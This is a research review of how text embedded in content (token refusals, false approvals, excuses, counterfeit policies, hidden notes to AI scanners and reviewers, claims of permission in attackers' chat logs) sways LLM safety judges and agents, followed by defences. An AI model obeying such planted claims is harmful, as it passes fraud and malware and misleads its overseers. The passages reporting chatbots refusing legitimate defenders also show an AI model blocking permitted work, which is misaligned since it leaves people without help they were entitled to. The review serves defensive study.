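Claimed authority beat or tied every other handwritten attack on all eight models compared. Most of these were small open models, several from 2023 or 2024, but the attack also worked on more recent models. Averaged over these tasks and an email-summary task, it succeeded 61% of the time on GPT-5.6 and 98% on Qwen3.5-9B. With no attack, the rates were 8% and 10%.

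It is unclear how much of this came from authority itself. In the example that Liu and colleagues give, the supposed organizers also say they have already decided to accept the paper, praise its quality and ask for a high score, so the text combines an authority claim with something close to an asserted verdict and a command. The setting may matter too, because conference organizers do decide which papers to accept, and a reviewing model therefore has some reason to defer to them on that question.

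### From agents to judges

An agent can act on a request without believing anything about it. Leong's assistants deleted files for a colleague who claimed no authority, probably because helping with requests was their job. Helping with requests isn't a safety judge's job, so a polite request gives the judge little reason to change a label. High success rates against agents may therefore overstate how often the same text would sway a judge.

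Low compliance rates can also be misleading, because an agent that doesn't act may have recognized the claim as false or may be reluctant to act at all. In one of Leong's setups, a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash carried out none of 50 authorized deletions, so its refusal of forged requests there doesn't show that it could tell them from real ones. Siu and colleagues found that agents failed to complete 37% of authorized requests even when they had full information.

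Results for a company's agents may not apply to its judges either. Anthropic's models never obeyed the explicit claims of authority in Leong's main tests. As a reviewer, Claude Haiku 5.5 also resisted the forged supervisor approval, but it accepted some made-up facts. A developer who relied on the agent results would have missed that weakness. The most informative comparison would give the same claim to the same model in both roles, but none of these studies did that.

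Agent studies show what information a model can lack. Siu and colleagues examined four related open-source systems for running agents and found that none gave the model a stable identifier for the user or a list of what that user may do. Agents refused 40% of unauthorized requests without this information or author labels, and 86% when the researchers supplied both. A judge in one of these systems would lack the same information and couldn't recover it by reading the content more carefully, so other software would have to check the permission.

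## Do excuses, disclaimers and refusal phrases change the verdict?

Chatbots often begin an answer with an apology, a disclaimer or a remark about what the answer is for. These phrases don't make a harmful answer less harmful, and most recent judges largely ignore them. But particular phrases still sway some judges. In the most careful test, a token refusal led GPT-4o-mini to pass 19.9% of flagged replies, and a claim that the material was for a university course led Llama Guard 4 to pass 12.3%.

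Chatbots also produce such phrases without any attacker, so the resulting errors can affect research on chatbot safety as well as filters.

### Nine additions to 600 replies

Zhou and colleagues took 600 replies from JailbreakBench that four older chatbots (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B) had written in response to published jailbreak attacks. Half of the replies complied with a harmful request and half refused. The researchers wrote nine short texts and placed them before or after the replies, which they left unchanged. Six of the texts could make a harmful reply look safe, and three could make a refusal look dangerous.

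The eight judges were a simple keyword filter, five prompted judges and two guard models. GPT-4o-mini served as two of the prompted judges, each time with different grading instructions. The table shows bypass rates for six of the judges, including GPT-4o-mini with the more general instructions.

| Text added to a harmful reply | GPT-4o-mini | Llama Guard 4 | DeepSeek-Chat | Qwen-Plus | Claude Haiku 4.5 | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
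|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token refusal | 19.9% | 8.3% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Claimed university course | 1.0% | 12.3% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Statement that the writer has weighed the ethics | 4.8% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Disclaimer | 2.8% | 2.2% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Imitation of reasoning about safety | 2.4% | 1.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Closing warning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
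| *Repeat disagreement* | 0.5% | 0.3% | 4.8% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The token refusal declined the request and then introduced the harmful answer anyway. It reversed a fifth of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts but hardly any of Claude Haiku 4.5's. The replies and the added refusal were the same for both models, so the difference must come from the judges.

The three largest effects, on GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4, remain significant after correction for the number of texts tested. DeepSeek's rates could all be due to chance.

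GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024, so its 19.9% rate is weak evidence about the judges a developer would choose in late 2026. Even on that model, different grading instructions reduced the rate to 1.7%. Zhou and colleagues used smaller and mid-range models as prompted judges and didn't test any company's strongest model.

gpt-oss-safeguard-20b shows that a guard model can ignore this kind of text almost entirely. But Kanwat got harmful requests past the same guard with other kinds of judge-directed text.

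The three texts meant to make refusals look dangerous had little effect on language-model judges, reversing at most 2.3% of correct verdicts. One of them reversed all of the keyword filter's correct verdicts. The filter is described as passing any reply that contains a refusal phrase, so the token refusal should also have reversed all of those verdicts, but the reported rate is 0%. The filter must work differently from its description, although this doesn't affect the other judges' results.

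### Does the claim matter more than the tone?

Zhou and colleagues divided the additions into those that make a new claim, such as the university course, and those that change only the tone. Across all nine texts, the claims reversed 6.2% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts, and the changes in tone reversed 2.1%. For Llama Guard 4, the figures were 5.3% and 1.7%. The gap was wider for harmful replies alone, where the claims reversed an average of about 10% of correct verdicts for both judges and the changes in tone reversed about 2%.

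These averages depend heavily on two texts. On GPT-4o-mini, the claimed course was less effective than three of the four tone changes, so making a claim is not enough. Some of the "tone" texts also make claims. The disclaimer offers an educational purpose as an excuse. In the ethics statement, which was the most effective tone text on both judges, the writer claims to have considered the possible harm and decided to answer, which is close to an asserted verdict. The closing warning was the only addition to a harmful reply that offered no excuse or reassurance, and no replies passed with it.

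The two strongest texts also combine several elements. The token refusal presents what follows as hypothetical, and the course text describes an authorized exercise as well as a course. Zhou and colleagues didn't test these elements separately, so the refusal may not account for all of the 19.9%.

They also had no neutral text of equal length as a control. The other additions are a partial substitute. Most of them had much smaller effects on the same judges, so extra words alone are unlikely to explain the largest rates.

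### Why asking again doesn't help

If a judge's errors were random, a developer could ask three times and take the majority verdict. Suppose a judge passes a particular altered reply with probability q each time. If the calls are independent, the majority passes it with probability:

$$3q^2(1-q) + q^3 = 3q^2 - 2q^3$$

A majority vote makes the judge's more frequent verdict even more likely, whether or not that verdict is correct. Voting therefore lowers the chance of error from q = 0.2 to about 0.10, but raises it from q = 0.9 to about 0.97.

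Llama Guard 4 almost always repeated its errors. With the course claim, 11.9% of flagged replies passed on all three repeats, compared with 12.3% on a single call. GPT-4o-mini was less consistent. The token refusal raised the rate at which its repeated verdicts disagreed from 0.5% to 10.0%, but 14.4% of flagged replies still passed all three times.

A stricter filter could block a reply if any of the three calls flagged it. The same figures show that 14.4% would still get past GPT-4o-mini and 11.9% past Llama Guard 4, because the judge makes the same error on all three calls. False alarms would probably increase.

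### Which harmful replies get through

The errors were much more common for some kinds of harm than for others. For each judge's most effective text, the table shows how many flagged replies passed. It leaves out harassment, which had only two replies.

| Kind of harm | GPT-4o-mini, token refusal | Llama Guard 4, claimed course |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 13 of 28 (46%) | 6 of 18 (33%) |
| Sexual content | 15 of 34 (44%) | 3 of 35 (9%) |
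| Physical harm | 10 of 34 (29%) | 1 of 32 (3%) |
| Privacy | 7 of 40 (18%) | 14 of 40 (35%) |
| Fraud | 6 of 39 (15%) | 1 of 39 (3%) |
| Expert advice | 3 of 24 (12%) | 3 of 23 (13%) |
| Economic harm | 2 of 33 (6%) | 5 of 33 (15%) |
| Government decisions | 2 of 40 (5%) | 1 of 40 (2%) |
| Malware and hacking | 0 of 17 (0%) | 0 of 15 (0%) |

Zhou and colleagues suggest that both judges are most reliable when the harmful content looks like code, because a framing sentence blends in better with prose. The zeros for malware fit this explanation, but the rest of the table fits it poorly. Replies about fraud, physical harm and government decisions are mostly prose, yet Llama Guard 4 passed almost none of them. The malware zeros also come from few replies. At its overall pass rate of 12.3%, Llama Guard 4 would still pass none of 15 malware replies about 14% of the time.

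The pattern across categories doesn't match the excuse either. The course was supposedly about cybersecurity and public safety, which is a better reason to discuss malware than to spread disinformation. If Llama Guard 4's verdicts depended on how well the excuse suited the content, malware should have been among the easiest categories to get through.

Which model wrote the reply also mattered, at least when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The token refusal got 39% of flagged Vicuna replies and 26% of flagged Llama-2 replies past GPT-4o-mini, but only 8% of those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Perhaps the harmful replies from Vicuna and Llama-2 were closer to borderline. The course claim got 10% to 15% of flagged replies past Llama Guard 4, depending on which model wrote them.

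### Additions that made judges stricter

Some additions helped the judges catch harmful replies. Llama Guard 4 originally missed 23 of the 300 harmful replies, but it flagged 16 of those (about 70%) when they ended with a warning that the information is dangerous. GPT-4o-mini originally missed 9 and flagged 7 of them with the warning. Neither judge passed a reply with the warning that it had flagged without it.

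A likely reason is that the warning is evidence against the reply. The judge has to find out whether the information is dangerous, and the writer has already said that it is. This fits the previous section's account, in which a judge treats statements in the content as evidence.

Claude Haiku 4.5 became stricter even when the added text was meant to be reassuring. The disclaimer and the imitation of reasoning each led it to flag 10 harmful replies it had missed, and neither caused any new misses. The same disclaimer made GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4 miss a few harmful replies. Judges may therefore differ in whether they treat such a phrase as a sign of safety or as an attempt to hide something.

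### What researchers already knew in 2025

The effect of the token refusal on GPT-4o-mini was partly predictable. In March 2025, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant reported in *Safer or Luckier?* that the same model strongly preferred replies with apologies. They asked 11 language models which of two chatbot replies was safer. In one test, the two replies were identical except that one began with an apology, so the right answer was a tie.

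GPT-4 Turbo nearly always chose the apologetic version, with a net preference (the share of wins minus the share of losses) of 97 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini's net preference was 76 points. But Command R Plus almost always recognized the tie, and Command R favored the version without the apology by 49 points.

When two replies are otherwise identical, even a slight preference for apologies can decide every comparison, so the 97 points are not a bypass rate. When the judges compared replies from two different chatbots, adding an apology to one chatbot's replies changed its win rate by at most 15 points. That is still enough to change which of two similar chatbots appears safer.

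Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant think the judges rely on a correlation. Chatbots usually apologize when they refuse, so an apology is a good sign that a reply is safe unless the rest of it shows otherwise. They also tested invented citations, which commonly appear in safe answers about misinformation. No judge clearly favored these, and about half the judges penalized replies that contained them. Judges that agreed more with human raters were not consistently less affected by such phrases.

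In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four judges trained to detect harmful content. They had a language model rewrite 100 replies, half of them harmful, in different styles, and people confirmed that the original labels still applied. Rewriting the replies as stories had the largest effect on the verdicts.

| Judge | Miss rate, original replies | Miss rate, rewritten as stories |
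|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% |

The HarmBench classifier's 24-point increase amounts to only 12 replies, but the test shows that style can affect the verdict even when nobody is trying to fool the judge. A command to call the reply safe caused at most one extra miss per judge. Surrounding the harmful reply with harmless text worked much better. It caused WildGuard, the most accurate of the four judges on the original replies, to miss every harmful reply.

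Both studies used models from 2023 and 2024, so their rates are out of date, but they established that a judge's accuracy on ordinary replies doesn't predict its resistance to changes in presentation. Zhou and colleagues added a cleaner test that kept the reply identical, so rewriting couldn't have made it less harmful.

### When should context change the verdict?

Zhou and colleagues count every changed verdict as an error, including those that followed the claim about a university course. One could object that such claims are sometimes true. A cybersecurity lecturer may need an explanation of how a piece of malware works, and a company may have authorized someone to try to break into its network. A judge that ignores all such context will block some legitimate work.

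Part of the disagreement is about what the judge has to decide. Zhou and colleagues asked whether a reply contained specific, usable help with a harmful request. Their scoring is right under that definition, because saying the request is for a course doesn't change what the reply contains. A deployed filter may have to decide whether a particular person should receive the reply, and that can depend on who the person is and what they are doing.

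Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) show in *Defensive Refusal Bias* that ignoring context can lead chatbots to refuse legitimate requests. They collected 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but three chatbots from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. The refusal rate was 21.8% for requests that mentioned an authorization or the competition and 11.6% for the others.

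Students might have mentioned their authorization mainly when asking about more sensitive matters. To test this, Campbell and colleagues rewrote the requests without the mention, and refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This suggests the statement itself made refusals more likely, perhaps because attackers use similar statements. But the overall rates imply that only about 140 requests contained such a statement, so the drop is about 11 refusals. The chatbots were also answering requests, not acting as safety judges.

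This study can't settle how much weight a claim deserves, because all the claims in it were true. A chatbot that believed everyone would have had a perfect score. The costs of both mistakes have to be considered. Let t be the share of such claims that are true, B the cost of blocking a legitimate user and H the cost of helping a harmful one. If the judge has nothing else to go on, accepting the claim is better when:

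$$tB > (1-t)H \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

If helping a harmful user is 20 times as bad as blocking a legitimate one, more than 95% of the claims have to be true to justify accepting them, but half is enough if the two mistakes are equally bad. People who disagree about excuses may therefore be thinking of different harms or different groups of users. The share of true claims can fall once attackers learn that a claim works.

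Judges also need to respond to some kinds of context. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges on messages containing slang and references from after July 2024. Explaining the unfamiliar terms raised the judges' average F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, by 0.06, or about 10%. Unlike an excuse, which the judge can only accept or reject as a claim about the sender, an explanation of slang helps the judge understand the message.

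The judges were much worse at following a changed policy. When Alloula and colleagues altered the definition of unsafe content, more than 15% of the verdicts should have changed, but only about 5% did. The judges changed more than twice as many verdicts when the instructions replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the neutral labels 1 and 2. They apparently understood the new rules but kept applying what training had taught them about safety.

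Alloula and colleagues warn that a judge that adapts more readily to context is also more vulnerable to incorrect information. Their results partly support this, since the judges that changed their verdicts most often after relevant explanations also tended to do so after irrelevant ones. The warning is plausible, but their experiment doesn't show how large the danger is. The irrelevant explanations didn't noticeably reduce accuracy, and the researchers didn't test false excuses.

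One way to avoid the trade-off is to check the context outside the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, people who do defensive security work can apply for special access. OpenAI may ask about their organization and intended work, and it reviews each application before granting access. OpenAI describes a similar programme in *Request Daybreak Access*, which requires identification, but acknowledges that this won't prevent all misuse. Approval is attached to the applicant's account, so someone else can't get it by claiming to be approved in a prompt.

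A judge may ignore even verified context if the developer passes it on as a change in the written policy. Many judges ignored such changes in the tests by Alloula and colleagues.

### What wrong verdicts do to published scores

Researchers also use safety judges to measure how often jailbreaks work. They attack a chatbot, collect its replies and report the share that a judge labels harmful. If a harmful reply starts with a perfunctory refusal and the judge labels it harmless, the chatbot looks safer than it is.

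Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the resulting bias. Let s be the true success rate, d the share of harmful replies that the judge flags and f its false-alarm rate. On average, the measured rate m is:

$$m = sd + (1-s)f$$

In their example, attacks succeed half the time on each of two chatbots, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But the measured success rate is 46% for one and 60% for the other, because the judge makes different mistakes on them. It flags 76% of the first chatbot's harmful replies and 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second.

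The results for GPT-4o-mini show how refusal phrases could cause such a gap. Suppose that attacks succeed half the time on both Vicuna and GPT-4, that all the harmful replies start with the token refusal, and that the judge makes no other errors. At the bypass rates of 39% and 8%, the measured success rate would be about 31% for Vicuna and 46% for GPT-4. Vicuna would look much safer only because the phrase causes the judge to miss more of its harmful replies.

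Zhou and colleagues couldn't show that their additions changed a real ranking, because most judges flagged between 93% and 100% of each chatbot's harmful replies, leaving the chatbots too close together to rank reliably. Even without additions, different judges ranked different chatbots as safest. For six of the seven language-model judges, resampling the replies left the same chatbot in first place only 39% to 85% of the time.

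Judges can also make attacks look more successful than they are. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) had people label 6,642 replies that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and people considered only 1,437 of them (about 22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and not harmful, but its description of the ratings fits the counts.) On a balanced selection of these replies, four other judges did little better than chance.

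The judges may still do better than chance on ordinary replies, because the researchers looked only at replies that one judge had already flagged, which leaves out the many obvious refusals. This selection also meant that they could find that judge's false alarms but not its misses. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues. A judge can wrongly flag some harmless replies and also pass harmful ones that contain a reassuring phrase.

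False alarms are especially misleading when an attack gets many tries. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies, an attack with 1,000 independent tries has a 63% chance of at least one false success. Schwinn and colleagues studied an attack that can try up to 10,000 times per request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after they corrected for false alarms.

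Using several judges is only a partial solution, because a panel can cancel out biases that differ between judges but not ones they share. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant got better results from a panel of three models, partly because they chose two with opposite biases, but apologies still affected its verdicts. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong.

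The wording of the judge's instructions can also change the verdict. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same replies with 12 versions of its instructions, all based on the same definition of harm. Depending on the version, Claude labelled between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's replies harmful, and the ranking of some closely matched chatbots changed. Most of this variation seems to come from copyright requests, where the rate varied by 39.6 percentage points, compared with at most 5.4 in any other category. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment doesn't show which version was most accurate.

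When researchers know a judge's error rates, they can correct the score by solving the earlier formula for s:

$$s = \frac{m-f}{d-f}$$

For the two equally safe chatbots in the example, this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60, which both equal 50%. The correction requires separate values of d and f for each chatbot and each kind of attack, which Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting. People therefore have to label a sample of the actual replies, with any apologies and disclaimers left in, because error rates from plain replies would miss the effect of those phrases.

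## What is known about commercial filters and real attempts?

Most measurements of text written to sway safety judges come from experiments in which researchers chose the items, wrote the instructions and called the model directly. Public evidence about commercial filters and real attempts is limited to a few outside tests, mostly of Jev, and notes and chat logs that attackers left behind. The notes and logs show that people try false claims and commands on AI systems, but they rarely show whether a safety judge changed its verdict.

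### What TypeSafe AI tells developers about Jev

Li and colleagues report that TypeSafe AI warns that adversarial content can change Jev's answers. The warning includes no figures, so a developer can't tell whether the problem affects one email in a thousand or one in four. It is also easy to miss, because TypeSafe AI's introduction to the product, where a new developer would start, doesn't mention it and describes Jev's answers as something code can use directly.

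The same introduction advises developers to split up any question that weighs several independent factors, ask about each factor separately and combine the answers in their own code. In their phishing test, Li and colleagues asked Jev a single question about each email, so a developer who follows this advice might see lower bypass rates than the 29% they measured. However, a false approval in the state would still be present for every question.

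The release notes for TypeSafe AI's *Jev* (version 1.14.0) describe small improvements to everything, with the largest expected in multilingual use. They don't mention a fix for prompt injection. The notes came out before the two outside tests of October 2026 described below, so they can't be a response to either.

The notes also make published rates harder to apply. TypeSafe AI planned to switch developers who request the latest version to 1.14.0 within a week, while *Nudge the Judge*, the largest of the outside tests, used 1.13.0. Developers can keep using 1.13.0 for now, and the company intends to give 60 days' warning before retiring it. Those who request the latest version may be running a model that nobody outside the company has tested against text written to sway a judge.

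Two experimental features, image support and much longer inputs, could make attacks easier. TypeSafe AI cautions that Jev is less reliable with both and doesn't vouch for either in production. With images turned on, an attacker could put text addressed to Jev inside a picture, where software that searches the written content for suspicious phrases wouldn't find it.

TypeSafe AI says in the notes that it dislikes public benchmarks. It published some internal scores, but told readers "Don't believe it entirely" and recommended that they trust tests on their own use cases. That advice is sensible for general ability, but for resistance to attack it leaves each customer to discover the same weakness separately, and most won't have anyone whose job is to look for it.

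### Outside tests of products

On 15 October 2026, a month after Jev's launch, researchers at Datadog Security Labs published an evaluation of Jev as a prompt injection detector. *Jev as a judge* (Frichette and Al-Kassar, 2026) showed that fake classification policies could steer Jev's decisions. Such text also got past a safeguard in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, that uses Jev to assess the risk of tool calls.

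Unlike a false approval, which covers a single item, a counterfeit policy redefines what counts as acceptable, so a judge could apply the forged rules correctly and still pass something harmful. Rules in the content can evidently compete with the developer's questions even when those questions are in a separate field.

Datadog has a commercial interest here because it offers a competing filter, AI Guard, which also uses a language-model judge to check prompts, responses and tool calls. This doesn't make the demonstration less valid, since anyone with access to Jev can try to repeat it, but testing the same counterfeit policies on AI Guard would be useful.

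A French news report from the same day, *« Sous le capot, ce sont des LLM »* (Baba Aissa, 2026), describes another demonstration, in which the security company HiddenLayer used a simple advertising banner to divert a browsing agent that relied on Jev. The setting is realistic because browsing agents constantly encounter advertisements from strangers. But the demonstration measured what the agent did, and diverting an agent isn't the same as getting a harmful item labelled safe.

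A year earlier, McCauley and Schulz (2025), writing for HiddenLayer, showed in *Same Model, Different Hat* that the text being screened could mislead the language-model detectors in OpenAI's Guardrails toolkit. They gave individual examples but no success rate, and included no reply from OpenAI.

Single demonstrations show that a failure is possible, but not how often a developer should expect it. *Nudge the Judge* (2026) reports rates for ten applications built on Jev. Attacks aimed at Jev reversed 79.8% of its decisions on average. The same attacks reversed 50.7% to 66.8% of the decisions made by nine general-purpose models, none of which faced attacks designed for it.

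These results don't contradict the much lower rates that Li and colleagues found on moderation, because the attackers in these tests had different aims and often more freedom. Developers still have no published success rate, from a vendor or an outside group, for an attack that uses one handwritten sentence against a complete product with its normal settings.

### Claims of permission in attackers' logs

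The best record of what attackers type comes from Talos, Cisco's threat research group, which studied prompt logs from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Hackers had exposed the logs by accident, and most of the hackers were using closed commercial models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro you've got this* reports no sophisticated encoding. Most of the time, the user just claimed to be allowed to do the task, and the model complied. Claims to own the equipment were among the most common. Other users described the work as part of a hacking competition or a bug bounty, a programme in which a company pays outsiders to report security flaws. In the terms used for safety judges, these are authority claims and excusing contexts. Talos saw them succeed on several companies' models.

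In one log, the operator of a bulk-mail system wanted to find out which of tens of millions of old addresses still worked by sending each one a message that looked like an account update. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up for the service and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". It kept its main objection when the operator argued about the law, but reversed its assessment after the operator falsely claimed that the addresses belonged to the service's own former users.

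The model dropped the objection and invented an innocent explanation for the names of the address files, which pointed to unrelated companies. Talos considers the operator's claim false because the operator had elsewhere described the files as separate audiences from other businesses. As in the refund tests by Yao and colleagues, an invented fact worked far better than argument, which had little effect.

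Other models objected only after they had helped. One user asked for a tool to test a home network's protection against denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a target with traffic. After some questions, the model built a basic tool. It began to object as devices connected to the system, including Android televisions. Talos thinks the user already controlled nearly 2,000 of these televisions. The user insisted that the devices were virtual machines, but the model kept refusing.

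A fraudster avoided repeating the claim by writing it into the assistant's persistent memory, along with a statement that every target had been approved in advance, so each new session began with the approval already in place. Hu studied a similar problem with shortened memory notes, but here the attacker wrote the unsupported authorization into memory on purpose.

Claims of permission didn't always work. When a user who seemed to be a beginner asked for tests of a company's systems, the model often required proof, such as a link to the bug bounty programme or a written agreement. It also refused to change anything on live systems, whether or not there was a bug bounty. At other times, the model complied after the user repeated that the work was for a bug bounty. In another case, the model refused and the attacker switched to an uncensored model, which complied without persuasion.

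Some of the claims were true, or appeared to be. One workspace listed the systems that a real bug bounty programme included and excluded, and the payments it offered. The model helped to produce more than 40 findings, and Talos judged the user to be a legitimate researcher. In many other cases, the analysts couldn't tell whether the user had a client or had made one up, even though they had the full logs and plenty of time, which a model usually lacks.

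Talos concludes that the models' safeguards gave little protection. That is a fair description of the logs, but the post doesn't give a success rate or the number of claims the models rejected. The sample is also skewed towards people careless enough to leave their logs exposed. Users who gave up after the first refusal would leave short logs with little to report, so persistent and successful users are probably overrepresented.

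More importantly, the users were addressing models that carry out requests, not safety judges. If a provider also ran a separate filter over these conversations, its verdicts would not normally appear in a log on the attacker's machine. So although the logs are good evidence that attackers try simple claims first, they are weak evidence of how a filter would respond.

### Notes to AI code scanners

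Security companies use language models to read files and code packages and judge whether they are dangerous, and some malware authors now leave notes for those models. A note in a comment or unused text doesn't affect how the program runs.

In June 2025, the security company Check Point described an early case in a malware prototype. In December 2025, Koi Security reported a note in a package on npm, a public collection of JavaScript code. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a script used against a target in Ukraine. It also cites two more security firms, Socket and StepSecurity, which found cases in malicious Python packages from a single campaign.

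| Where the note appeared | What the note did | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Malware prototype, 2025 | Ordered the model to report that it had found no malware | Failed on both models that Check Point tried |
| npm package, 2025 | Ordered the model to forget what it knew, and claimed that the code was legitimate and tested | None reported |
| Python packages, found by StepSecurity | Ordered the model to disregard the malicious code and report the package as clean | None reported |
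| Python packages, found by Socket | Imitated system instructions and included content that breaks AI companies' policies | None reported |
| Script used in Ukraine, 2026 | Asked for forbidden help, so that the model would refuse to continue | None reported |

Check Point's case is the only one that includes a test of the note itself. The company gave the sample to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and neither obeyed the note. This is consistent with the low success rate of commands on most guard models, but the test covered only one note and two general-purpose models, both from 2025.

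The npm note combined a command with an asserted verdict, the kind of claim that worked best against Jev on phishing. Such a claim may work less well in code, because a scanner can read the program itself, and similar comments made no significant difference in Thornton's code-review test. The package had about 17,000 downloads, but that doesn't show the note worked, since people can download a package whether or not an AI scanner has read it.

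The spread of such notes is also not evidence that they work. Adding one takes the author almost no effort, so it is worth doing even if it fools only one scanner in a thousand. The risk is that ordinary programs rarely need to include text addressed to an AI scanner, so a defender who finds such a note has a good reason to look at the file more closely.

### Making a scanner refuse

The script that ESET analysed downloads a program that installs further malware. UAC-0099, a group aligned with Russia, used it in the early stages of an attack. A comment in the script asked for guidance on building a nuclear weapon. Unlike a false approval, the comment was apparently meant to make an AI scanner refuse the request and stop before it reached the malicious code.

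Here the attacker wants the file to look as forbidden as possible, so that the scanner's own safety training makes it stop reading. The attack doesn't depend on the scanner accepting a false claim. ESET reports this as an attempt but doesn't show that any scanner stopped reading.

Whether a refusal would help the attacker depends on the surrounding software. If the software blocks every file that the model won't analyse, the comment makes detection more likely. If it sends the file to a human, the attacker gains at most a delay. The attack succeeds only if the software treats a missing answer as if the scanner had found nothing.

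The trick probably works best on general-purpose models. A guard model that can only answer "safe" or "unsafe" has no way to refuse, and a request for help with a nuclear weapon should push it towards "unsafe". The same goes for a decision model that chooses from a fixed list.

Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* recounts that during a July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the company's main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data. Talos presents this as safeguards blocking legitimate defenders, and nothing suggests that the intruders had planted text to cause the refusal. Still, the incident makes the idea behind the nuclear comment more credible, because material from an attack can be enough to stop a model from helping.

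ESET also mentions an npm package whose main file repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious script, apparently to use up the amount of text that the scanner's model can read at once. This too is an attempt to prevent a verdict on the code rather than to obtain a favourable one.

### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

Researchers have addressed AI reviewers in much the same way. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions in 17 preprints, which are papers posted online before formal review, from 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions were in white or tiny type that a human reader would overlook, and most were short commands to give a positive review or leave out criticism.

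One co-author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by having an AI write their reviews. Such a trap can work only if the instruction leaves a recognisable mark in the review, such as an unusual word. A command to praise the paper doesn't leave such a distinctive mark, and it benefits the author if nobody notices.

The newspaper documented attempts but didn't show that any of them changed a review or got a paper accepted. The paper-grading experiments described earlier make it plausible that some attempts worked. The result in a real case would depend on which model the reviewer used, whether the reviewer's software passed the hidden text to the model, and whether the reviewer edited the model's output.

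Even a proven success would concern a quality grader, not a safety judge.

### Commercial filters with no published rate

The controlled tests by Li, Kanwat, Zhou and their colleagues cover Jev, downloadable guard models from Meta, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and OpenAI, and general-purpose models with grading instructions. They leave out most of the filters that large companies sell or run as a service:

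- OpenAI's hosted moderation service
- Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety
- Amazon Bedrock Guardrails
- Google Cloud's Model Armor
- the classifiers that Anthropic runs on its own models
- Datadog's AI Guard

None of them seems to have a public bypass rate for plain commands or false approvals. The same is true of the big email providers' spam and phishing filters, even though email is the task where false approvals worked best against Jev. The companies may well have measured these rates privately.

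Results for one model may not apply to a related product. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, is separate from its hosted moderation service.

A complete product may also do better than the judge inside it would alone. An email provider can check whether a message really came from the address it shows, whether its links lead to known scam sites and how many other people received the same text, and a false line about a compliance review doesn't affect any of these checks. A 29% bypass rate for a judge that sees only the email would then overstate how many extra scams reach an inbox. But a small company that connects a single judge directly to its chatbot or agent may have no other check, in which case the judge's own bypass rate would apply.

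Customers can test whether false claims of approval sway a filter without special access. They need a set of harmful items from their own traffic that the filter already flags, and a few false approvals of the kind a fraudster might add. The set has to be fairly large, because finding no failures in a small test is weak evidence that the filter resists false approvals.

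## What makes a judge ignore such text?

Developers can rewrite the judge's instructions, retrain it, control what it reads, or take part of the decision away from it. Some of these changes cut error rates more than tenfold, but researchers have tested them on different judges and usually tested each against only one kind of text. The table compares how well they work against commands, false approvals (authority claims and asserted verdicts) and excuses. "Should" marks a result inferred from how the defence works, not measured directly.

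| Defence | Commands | False approvals | Excuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to grade only the content | Should help | Should help on moderation, less on phishing | Large improvement on one older model |
| Warning in the instructions | Should help | Should help little, since a statement isn't an instruction | Not enough in one test |
| Training the judge to score the worst part | Should work | Should work | Should work, but true context would lose its effect too |
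| Pattern detector | Catches common phrasings | Should miss most | Should miss most |
| Withholding text from the judge | Works on anything the judge never reads | Same | Same, but true context disappears too |
| Permission check in software | A command can't change the record | Replaces the claim with a lookup | Helps only if the purpose is on record |
| Human review of uncertain verdicts | Fails if the judge is confidently wrong | Same | Would have caught all seven passes in one test |

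### Instructions that grade only the content

The easiest change is to the grading instructions, or rubric. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge the same replies under two rubrics. The token refusal got 19.9% of flagged replies through under the first rubric and 1.7%, or five replies, under the second.

The first rubric already included a warning that a reply is still unsafe if it begins by refusing and then supplies the details. Under the second, shorter rubric, the judge must ignore tone, disclaimers and framing, and grade only whether the reply contains specific, convincing and actionable harmful content.

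Zhou and colleagues conclude that the warning wasn't enough and that the content-only rubric closed the gap. The numbers support this, but the rubrics differ in more than one way. Both required the model to say whether the reply refuses, but only the first asked this as a separate question. A token refusal makes "yes" a likely answer to that question, which may then have made the model less likely to call the same reply unsafe. Nobody has tested the first rubric with that question removed.

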